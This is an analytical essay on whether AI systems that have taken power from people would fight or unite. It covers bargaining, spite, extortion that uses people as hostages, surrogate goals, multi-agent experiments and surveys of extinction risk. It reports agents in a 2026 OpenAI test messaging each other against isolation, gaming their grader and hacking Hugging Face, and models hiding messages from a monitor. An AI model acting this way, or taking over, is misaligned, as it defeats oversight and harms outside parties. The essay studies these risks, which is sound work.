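Some AI systems might also want to hurt their rivals. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes a purely spiteful agent as one that behaves as if its goal were to frustrate another agent's aims. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely, but milder versions could still make war more likely.

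Suppose each party in Fearon's example counts every dollar the other receives as a loss of 50 cents to itself. Neither would then accept less than about $43, so the range of acceptable splits shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. If each dislikes the other's gains as much as it likes its own, only an even split is as good as war for both.

Training could produce this attitude by accident. A system that succeeds by scoring higher than its opponents can benefit from lowering their scores, even if this also lowers its own score somewhat. Developers could reduce the risk by finding and changing training environments that reward such behaviour.

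### What inspection could fix

Clifton thinks very capable AI systems might overcome secrecy and mistrust in ways that people can't. A system could let a rival inspect a copy of it to learn how strong it is and what it has committed to. If full disclosure would reveal a dangerous weakness, copies of both systems could examine each other and report only what was needed for a deal. The systems could also build a joint successor to carry out their treaty, as the two superintelligences in *AI 2027* do.

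But a system could hand over a fake copy with gentler aims, or keep a more aggressive one hidden elsewhere. Even a genuine copy might realise that it was being inspected and behave differently. Letting a rival read the original directly from its machines would help, but it wouldn't reveal copies running elsewhere, and it might expose the original to theft or sabotage. A trusted third party could host both systems and vouch for them, but one that neither side could corrupt might be hard to find in a war for control of the world.

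Clifton gives three other reasons why capable systems might still fight. A system that spends time making itself easier to inspect may fall behind its rivals. Early systems may be able to start a war before they can redesign themselves or understand one another's inner workings. And some systems may be so complex that others can learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them.

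Inspection also doesn't solve the problem of incompatible demands, because the systems may still have to commit before they know what the others have done. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency could even make aggressive commitments more tempting by making them more credible. Clifton similarly warns that small improvements in AI systems' ability to make binding commitments could lead to more threats and damage, even if perfect disclosure and commitment would prevent many wars.

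If so, war is most likely in the early years, when AI systems can already fight but can't yet verify each other's promises. People would also be more likely at that stage than later to have labour or knowledge they could bargain with. But a war that began early might end in a unified order once the combatants learned to make binding treaties, perhaps before people had regained any influence.

Even combatants that want to limit a war may fail. Goldstein uses a game in which two sides each get 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often relied on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. Two AI systems might find other boundaries, but if neither has cities or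 civilians to protect, a ban on harming people would be a less obvious one.

### How a failed threat could be worse than extinction

A war that kills everyone is no worse than extinction. A worse outcome would require someone to cause vast suffering, and bargaining could give them a reason to do so.

Suppose system A wants territory held by system B, and B cares somewhat about people because its training partly succeeded. A looks for the outcome B would give up the most to prevent. That might be mass death, but B may care even more about preventing long and terrible suffering, so A threatens to cause it. B refuses to give in, either because it thinks A is bluffing or because it has bound itself never to yield to threats. A gains nothing in this dispute by carrying out the threat, but it may have bound itself to do so to make the threat credible, or it may want future opponents to take its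 threats seriously. A then carries out the threat, and people suffer because of a dispute over territory.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a similar danger for an AI system that controls valuable resources and tries to infer what people want. A rival could extort resources from it by threatening to violate human preferences as effectively as possible, for example by killing people.

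Such a threat can be worth making even if it rarely works. Suppose A would gain 40 if the threat worked and lose 5 if it failed and A carried it out. Even if A carried out every failed threat, it would come out ahead on average if B had more than about an 11% chance of giving in.

This kind of harm gives leverage only if some party cares about it. Redwood Research's notes suggest that an AI system with even faint concern for people might spare them, but the same concern could make them useful hostages. People could also become targets because they care about one another, as long as they still had something worth extorting, such as access to a power station.

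So the combatant most likely to help people recover could also expose them to outcomes worse than extinction. Suppose that in half of all conflict worlds one combatant cares about people, and that every recovery and every outcome worse than extinction happens in that half. Within that half, recovery then has a 20% chance and an outcome worse than extinction has a 2% chance. If bleak survival has a 30% chance whether or not a combatant cares about people, conflict is worth 19.5 when one does and only 1.5 when none does. The unified order, at 5.35, falls between them. But if an outcome worse than extinction is worth −1,000 instead of −100, conflict is worth 1.5 in both cases, less than the unified order at 4.45.

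Spite could cause similar harm without any demand or threat. If B cares about people and A wants B's aims to fail, making people suffer serves A's purpose directly. An unforgiving system might also keep punishing long after it had won, while a system that carried out a threat only to protect its reputation might stop once it had shown that it follows through.

### When neither side cares about people

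Many AI wars might not involve torturing people for leverage. If one system wants red paperclips, its rival wants blue ones, and neither cares about people, torturing people would give neither any leverage. They would threaten each other's factories and paperclips instead. People might starve or die in the fighting, but neither system would have a reason to prolong their suffering.

This is a strong objection to the idea that AI wars in general are likely to end in something worse than extinction. It applies less well to systems trained on human writing and rewarded for pleasing people, since some of these might develop a distorted concern for people instead of none. Indifferent systems could also cause suffering as a by-product, for instance by using workers that are digital minds able to feel pain. But they could do that in peacetime too, so this risk isn't a clear reason to prefer a unified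 order.

### Cruelty without a rival

A unified order would remove most of the reasons for AI systems to threaten one another, but it would also remove any rival that might stop a cruel ruler, so the cruelty could last as long as the order did. Partly successful training could again be dangerous. It might produce an AI system that wants people to exist but doesn't care whether they are happy, and keeps billions of them alive in misery. Or it might produce one that values obedience and punishes everyone who falls short.

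In the example, the worst outcome is ten times as likely in the conflict world as under the unified order. If it lasted ten times as long under the unified order, and so were ten times as bad there (−1,000), it would lower the expected value of each option by 1, and conflict's lead would grow from 5.15 to 6.05. A person who cares most about preventing extreme suffering therefore can't choose between the options on likelihood alone.

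If the worst outcome is equally bad in both worlds, the two options still have equal expected value when that outcome is valued at about −670. Conflict therefore has the higher expected value only if the worst outcome is less than about 6.7 times as bad as recovery is good. Excluding the worst outcome, conflict's expected value is 6.05 higher, but conflict also makes that outcome 0.9 percentage points more likely, so a loss of about 672 (6.05 ÷ 0.009) offsets the advantage.

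People can test their view by asking whether they would prefer painless extinction to a gamble with an 87% chance of recovery and a 13% chance of the worst outcome. Someone who judges by expected value and prefers extinction considers the worst outcome bad enough to favour the unified order.

The threshold changes greatly with the probabilities. In the table below, the chance of extinction falls by as much as the chance of the worst outcome rises, and vice versa.

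| Chance of worst outcome: unified order | Chance of worst outcome: conflict | How many times as bad as recovery is good it must be to cancel conflict's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 15 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2.1 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 12 |
| 1% | 1% | No amount is enough |

If the worst outcome is more likely under the unified order than under conflict, then the worse that outcome is, the stronger the case for conflict. It could be more likely under the unified order if the warring AI systems would be indifferent to people but a unified ruler might be cruel. If the warring systems would care enough about people to use them as hostages, the risk is more likely to be higher under conflict.

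### Giving threats a harmless target

Giving an AI system a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose only purpose is to attract threats, can reduce the damage threats do. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could tell his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob is unharmed.

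In an AI war, a system that cared about people could adopt an aversion to something harmless, such as Baumann's example of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, that was as strong as its aversion to people being hurt. A rival might then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to hurt people. If the system refused the rival's demands, nobody would suffer, but extortion could still work because the system might give up territory to stop the sphere from being made.

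The rival has to believe that the new aversion is real. Baumann suggests that AI systems might prove this by letting others simulate them, but a rival could again suspect that the copy was fake. Threatening the surrogate also has to be about as attractive as threatening people. If the surrogate threat is harder to carry out, the rival may go back to threatening people, and if it is much easier, the surrogate encourages extortion. If a surrogate makes extortion less profitable, the rival might also punish the system for adopting it by targeting what the system originally cared about.

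A later paper, *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019), examines how uncertainty makes this balance difficult. A rival may know things the target doesn't about what it would lose by carrying out either threat, such as how other parties would react. The target then can't easily choose a surrogate that is equally attractive to every possible rival.

A rival could also threaten people and the surrogate together. Baumann suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that a rival who wants a bigger threat can make a bigger sphere. If several friendly AI systems in a war all care about people but each has a different surrogate, a single threat against people still puts pressure on them all, so they would need to coordinate their surrogates. Each system would also have to bind itself to keep its surrogate, since an agent that now disvalues platinum spheres has a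 reason to remove that weakness or to protect the spheres with yet another surrogate.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats, in this case threats to burn money, as they would to ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat, and compared how often the models gave in to each. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Additional training worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which a model detected the surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and answered the translation without seeing the original.

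The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by only about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the models with additional training. This is encouraging, but the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were old by 2026, and they could only give in or refuse. The experiment also didn't test whether a hostile AI system would believe in a surrogate goal and redirect its threats.

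If surrogate goals did work, their value would depend on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose they halved the chance of that outcome in the conflict world, and extinction happened instead in those cases. If the worst outcome is valued at −100, this would add only 0.5 to the conflict world's expected value. At −1,000, it would add 5, raising the expected value from 1.5 to 6.5, above the unified order's 4.45.

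### Agreeing to fail less badly

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies people who let representatives play a game for them. The people can make such an improvement by changing their representatives' instructions, without agreeing on what the result should be.

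This works only if the representatives behave predictably enough. According to *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), proofs typically assume that players rule out any option that is worse than another whatever their opponents do, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. A threat to burn money can then replace a threat to hurt someone without changing who gives in. If a representative took the new threat less seriously, the guarantee would fail.

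AI systems could also agree in advance on what to do if negotiations fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two systems bargaining over the values of a joint successor. One demands 50% of the influence and the other demands 80%. These demands are incompatible, and the second system would set off a doomsday device if bargaining failed. Both could instead submit programs that keep the same demands but also propose a less destructive response if the demands conflict. If the proposals match, the systems still fight for control, but without the device.

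*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that the paper gives conditions under which every agent would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. This would greatly reduce the harm from a clash, but it requires assumptions about what the agents believe and can verify. Making failure less harmful could also tempt agents to demand more, as insurance can encourage carelessness. The Center therefore expects agents to join only if doing so doesn't encourage the others to raise their demands.

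People couldn't rely on such an agreement to protect them, because it guarantees only that the bargaining agents are no worse off. Giving up a doomsday device would probably help people too. But two systems that don't care about people might agree to spare each other's factories and fight over inhabited land instead, which would benefit both systems but might kill more people.

Advanced AI systems would have good reasons to find such agreements themselves, and the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks they probably will. But it worries that earlier choices could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when consulting people is impossible.

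## Experiments and incidents: whether AI systems ally or fight

Bargaining theory explains why powerful AI systems would have reason to avoid war and how they might end up in one anyway, but we can't use it to predict which is more likely. Existing systems offer some evidence. Researchers have made AI agents share fishing grounds and govern imaginary countries, and economists have studied pricing software at real petrol stations. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at one company worked together to attack another company's computers without being asked.

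This evidence is mostly about whether AI systems would fight or unite, while the percentages in the example describe what would happen to people in each case. Even if experiments proved that AI systems nearly always ally, conflict would still be worth 10.5 and the unified order 5.35, though a war would be harder to start and to keep going. To change those values, an experiment would have to show how AI wars end for people or whether any combatant would protect them, and none of the experiments below measures either.

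### Failing to cooperate, and cooperating against people

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. In conflict, their goals partly differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete or stay apart.

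Conflict in this sense is much broader than war and includes lawsuits and the overfishing of lakes. Whether an agreement counts as collusion depends on the point of view. If two misaligned AI systems signed a treaty at people's expense, they would see it as a success and everyone else would see it as collusion.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. They think conflict and collusion could instead get worse as systems become more capable, because those problems come from the agents' goals.

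To show how AI systems can fail to coordinate, researchers retrained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to move aside for emergency vehicles in different directions. One learned the American rule of moving right, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving left. In simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

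The gap is too large to be luck. It shows that a little extra training can make two copies of the same model incompatible, and systems from different companies could differ much more. But the drivers had to act immediately, without agreeing on a rule first, while AI systems competing for control of the world might have months to talk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a war could start by accident, in a clash lasting seconds, than that it would continue by accident.

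### Shared lakes and imaginary crises

In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents share a lake to fish, a pasture to graze or industrial pollution to manage. Each agent can gain by taking more, but if they all take too much, the resource collapses. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models, and the best kept the resource going only 54% of the time.

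Collapse hurt all the agents, like a war that both sides would have done better to avoid. But collapse doesn't require hostility, since agents that plan badly will also empty a lake. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may plan well enough to do better. Better planning wouldn't necessarily help people, because every agent in the test needs the lake, while AI systems at war might have no use for the things that keep people alive.

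Simulated international crises resemble war more closely. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had AI agents run eight countries, testing five widely available language models in the role. All five escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available, and arms races developed even from neutral starting positions. Hammond and colleagues also cite studies in which language models were more aggressive than people in military simulations and made inconsistent decisions in crises.

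It is hard to know how much of this aggression comes from the models themselves and how much from the role they were given. The models learned from human writing, which probably gives more space to crises that led to war than to crises that ended peacefully, so a model playing a president may escalate because it is following a familiar kind of story. It also loses nothing when its imaginary country is destroyed, whereas an AI system in a real war could lose any chance of achieving its goals.

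Researchers could separate the explanations by keeping the payoffs the same and changing the story, for instance by turning the countries into companies that share a market. If the escalation disappeared, it probably came from the role the models were given, whereas if it remained, that would be better evidence that they handle rivalry badly. The existing simulations are a good reason for governments not to let such models run a real crisis, but they are much weaker evidence on whether AI systems with aims of their own would go to war over those aims.

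### Looking for spite

An agent might attack in a simulated crisis because it misjudges the danger or because it wants the other side to suffer. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes how the Center on Long-Term Risk would look for spite and other traits that make conflict more likely.

Besides spite, which Taylor defines much as Clifton does, the list includes vengefulness (spite towards agents that the system believes have wronged it) and a preference for risk. A risk-seeking system prefers actions that make its final share of resources more variable. War usually does this, so such a system would be more willing to fight and might turn down the peaceful bargains that Fearon describes.

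By Taylor's definition, a system prefers a result only if it chooses actions it expects to produce that result, and does so in a wide range of situations, including some unlike its training. One kind of war game can't show that a system does this. Taylor would compare different tests of the same trait, check whether small changes in wording alter the results, and search for cases that a test gets wrong.

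Some useful behaviour also looks a lot like spite. Punishing cheats just enough to deter them helps keep the peace, but punishing them far more heavily could turn a small dispute into a disaster. Taylor asks whether training a model to resist exploitation would also make it more punitive. If so, developers trying to protect their systems from blackmail might make wars between those systems worse.

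Taylor also describes experiments by Maxime Riché on whether spite spreads from one setting to another. Some use games based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Riché trains a model to play these games spitefully and then tests it in other settings. In another version, Riché trains the model to help a spiteful user and checks whether it still acts spitefully when nobody asks it to.

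The Center on Long-Term Risk has also studied whether training on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, makes models spiteful in general. In its review of 2025, the center described this work as unpublished, so we have no figure from it for how often ordinary training produces spite.

Its published work is on a related problem called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious in unrelated situations. Examples of cheating on tasks can be enough to cause this, and one case study found the effect even with training data that contained no bad behaviour. So a system could become cruel without anyone intending it. It is still unknown how often this would happen, or whether the cruelty would persist in a system powerful enough to fight a war.

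Even a good test might not settle them. Taylor admits that researchers can't yet simulate high-stakes conflicts well enough to check their predictions, and may never be able to. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model shows no spite in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% per decision, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that made 1,000 similar decisions during a war would have about a 95% chance of acting spitefully at least once. This assumes that its wartime decisions would resemble those in the trials, which they might not.

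### Collusion at the petrol pump

The best evidence of cooperation between rivals comes from much simpler software. In 2017, many German petrol stations began to use algorithms that set prices according to past prices, information about competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues report a study by Assad and colleagues which found that adopting these algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The algorithms had apparently learned not to undercut one another.

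Unlike the laboratory games, this involved real money and competing owners. The cooperation also harmed a third party, the drivers, much as a pact between AI systems might harm people. But petrol stations can cooperate easily because their prices are public, a station that cuts its price can expect the others to follow within hours, and no station can destroy another overnight. Cooperation would be much harder for AI systems that hid their strength and could win by striking first.

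High prices don't always mean cooperation either. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed at about $24 million, far too much for either seller to sell a copy. The programs' rules worked badly together, but someone who saw only the prices might have suspected a cartel.

AI systems that made a deal against people might have to hide it. Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked language models to pass secret messages inside innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and the much older GPT-2 never did. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but the researchers told them to, so the experiment measures ability, not inclination.

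A 26% success rate is too low for a negotiation, because if each message independently had that chance, five in a row would get through only about 0.1% of the time. But the more advanced models did better, and all the models tested were old by 2026. Success also rose considerably when the two models shared background knowledge that the watcher lacked. This would give copies of one system an advantage over different systems, since copies have far more in common.

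### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The largest known case of unwanted cooperation happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

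OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's report didn't include the number of attackers, but OpenAI confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

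Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task was in much the same position as an insolvent savings bank, because it was certain to fail if it followed the rules.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the program that marked their work operated, so that they could find a general way to fool it. They had already discovered how to produce the answers by cheating, but they thought the program would check the records of their actions and disqualify them. Much of their alliance was based on this shared belief, which was false. OpenAI had no such check, and according to METR the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they had.

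The group was fairly well organised. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that started with this coordinator, either directly or through others. The agents developed signals for claiming a piece of work or telling others to stop, but they still got in one another's way and sometimes came into conflict, even though they shared a goal.

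Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the result. These agents often had little to lose, so their choice may not show loyalty. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and one recruiter argued that its target had already lost any chance of a score.

METR counted 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined it, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. This doesn't mean that 90% of AI agents would join such an attack, because fewer than one in ten of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the board, and those that did were mostly the ones with the most reason to cheat.

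The agents also didn't have to agree on how to divide a prize, which is the main problem in bargaining theory. A trick that fooled the marking program for one agent would work for the others, so they gained by sharing it. Two AI systems that each wanted to control the same planet would have much more to disagree about.

Training may explain much of the agents' cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit into settings where it had not given them the tool. METR notes that agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. If so, some were following orders rather than choosing an ally. Ruthenis's two industrial nations make their deal because each expects to gain from it. An AI system that cooperated for that reason might stop once it no longer expected to gain. One that cooperated out of habit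 might continue for longer, but it might also follow orders from a hostile system.

The setting also mattered. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later tests, it found that the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they worked with the instructions and software of its public products. Because this tendency changes so much with the instructions, it is a poor guide to what a system would do if nobody could instruct it.

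The agents were at peace with one another but still targeted Hugging Face, which had no dispute with them, because it might have held a clue. This is slight evidence that AI systems in a unified order could get along well with one another and still harm people who were in their way. But the harm in this case was breaking into computers and copying data, and METR's inquiry didn't cover whether the agents would have done anything more harmful.

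### Copies and strangers

All these agents ran on OpenAI models, about 95% on a single internal model and the other 5% on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". They also understood very terse messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar systems working on similar tasks.

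Some decision theorists would expect copies to cooperate even without this inclination. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy can reason that its opponent will probably make the same choice it does, so if it cooperates, the opponent probably will too. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems may often face opponents built on the same model. The argument weakens as the two systems become less alike, and it gives no reason to trust an unrelated system.

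So the incident should change our estimate of whether rivals would unite only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks rival AI systems are equally likely to unite or to fight. They would expect to see copies cooperating on this scale with a probability of 90% if rivals tend to unite, and 70% if rivals tend to fight. After the incident, their probability that rivals would unite should be

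0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 56%.

Now suppose that agents from two competing companies had formed a secret pact, and that the probability of this was 40% if AI systems are inclined to ally and 5% if they are inclined to fight. The estimated probability that they are inclined to ally would rise to 89%. This pact would be much stronger evidence because it would be surprising if rival systems were inclined to fight.

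According to METR, agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, so the behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI's agents. But groups of agents that each cooperate within their own company could just as easily fight each other as ally, since cooperation makes a group stronger whatever it does with that strength. If agents cooperate only with their own developer's models, the incident shows more about how one side in an AI war would organise itself than about how the two sides would make peace.

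METR's inquiry faced the same question. Its researchers had only a few days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a misleading description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case of the model lying to its researchers, but it couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Carelessness could also explain the problems, since the analysis agents made many other errors.

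Researchers could better test whether models favour their own kind by keeping an agent's task and stakes the same and changing its partner, which could be a copy, another model from the same developer, or a competitor's model. They would also have to vary what they told the agent about its partner, since an agent might favour anything labelled as a copy and fail to recognise a real one. The prize would have to be something the partners couldn't both have in full. A war between developers' systems would look more likely if agents shared the prize with copies but fought other models, while a unified order would look more likely if they shared it with any partner that could keep a bargain.

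## Surveys: how likely and how bad people think the outcomes are

Surveys might help estimate the percentages in the example and how much a life without power is worth, which experiments with AI agents can't do. Thousands of people have estimated how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, and researchers have asked the public how bad human extinction would be. But most of those likelihood estimates combine extinction and permanent loss of power in one answer, which makes them nearly useless for choosing between the two.

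### Two outcomes in one answer

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question, as worded in the group's *FAQ*, is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents instead get a version about people's inability to control advanced AI, or one limited to the next 100 years.

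AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general version of the question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

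People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34.1%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

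Such figures don't help with the AI choice because they combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. In the example, the chance of one or the other is 99% under the unified order and 90% in the conflict world. Conflict therefore looks slightly safer, although it is six times as likely to end in extinction or worse.

The missing detail can also reverse the ranking. If bleak survival is worth 20, the unified order scores 18.7 and conflict scores 15. If the conflict world's chances of bleak survival and extinction were swapped, to 59% and 30% respectively, conflict would score 20.8 and rank first. The answer to the joined question would be 90% in both cases.

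The word "similarly" causes another problem, because respondents have to decide whether a loss of power is bad enough to count. Two people who both expect a comfortable life under AI rule will answer differently if only one of them considers it a disaster. The safety leaders' comments show how much such interpretations can vary. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence after people were gone.

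AI Impacts deliberately combined the outcomes because it was interested in any scenario that would effectively end humanity. This is reasonable for deciding how much to spend on preventing all such scenarios. AI Impacts concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that respondents' written comments suggest extinction may be a small part.

Other surveys combine even less similar outcomes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

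### Estimates that separate the outcomes

A few researchers have asked about extinction alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues. The study's participants included 88 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
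|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

Subtracting the AI experts' 3% from the researchers' 10% doesn't give a valid estimate of the chance of disempowerment without extinction, because the two groups were different people answering in different years about different periods. Even within one group, the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median of the differences between each person's two answers.

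SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. In the survey, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. At least 10% therefore rated loss of control as likely without rating destruction as likely, so some people treat the two as different outcomes. The survey doesn't give the probability of either, since "somewhat likely" could mean 30% to one person and 70% to another. Loss of control also needn't be permanent.

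AI Impacts comes closest to separating the outcomes when it asks how much concern different scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In the 2024 survey, 46% of researchers felt substantial or extreme concern about AI systems with the wrong goals gaining great power and reducing people's role in decisions, and 43% felt the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues point out that people may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. Two people could therefore give the same answer even if one expects a mild loss of power and the other fears an unlikely but brutal one.

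None of these questions distinguishes one dominant AI from several rivals, and even a perfect estimate of the chance of extinction after an AI takeover would not show whether war or a unified order is better. Redwood Research's rough figure of 25% averages over every kind of takeover. It is consistent with the example's 9.9% for a unified order and 59% for conflict if about 31% of takeovers lead to war, but it is equally consistent with a 25% chance in both cases. To help answer this question, a survey would have to ask respondents to assume that people had lost control, and then to estimate the chances of recovery, bleak survival, extinction and something worse, separately for a lasting unified order and for a war.

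### Who answers, and to what wording

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event about AI risk answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the wording and the dates also differed. The summit's attendees were also unrepresentative, since its organisers mostly invited people who already took such risks seriously.

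AI Impacts tries harder to avoid self-selection by paying respondents and not mentioning extinction in its invitation. In 2023, researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median, 5%, as the whole sample. So the figure probably doesn't come from people with a strong interest in the subject, though the low response rate leaves some doubt. Portfolio adds that the latest sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

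Wording is harder to correct for. In both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5% when AI Impacts asked about AI advances in general and 10% when it asked about people's inability to control AI. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to catastrophe, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two versions. Perhaps mentioning loss of control reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

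Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect among college graduates. Some of them first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of the other graduates. An effect of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents' 5% means something so small, because it knows of only one such result and because researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. These reasons fairly support the claim that many researchers are worried, but they don't justify relying on the surveys for a choice that can depend on whether the chance of recovery is 4% or 6%.

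Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of AI Impacts' question and reports the complaint that speculation about the future distracts from present harms such as discrimination. Combining two outcomes in one question does make exaggeration easy, because a headline writer can shorten "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction".

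Expertise in AI also helps with only some of these questions. Researchers who build AI systems may know better than most people how likely the systems are to escape control. But publishing at a machine-learning conference gives them little practice in judging whether the winner of an AI war would keep a promise to its human allies.

### How bad extinction seems

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on how bad people think such outcomes are. The 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and British students. They compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then judged whether more value is lost between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and extinction.

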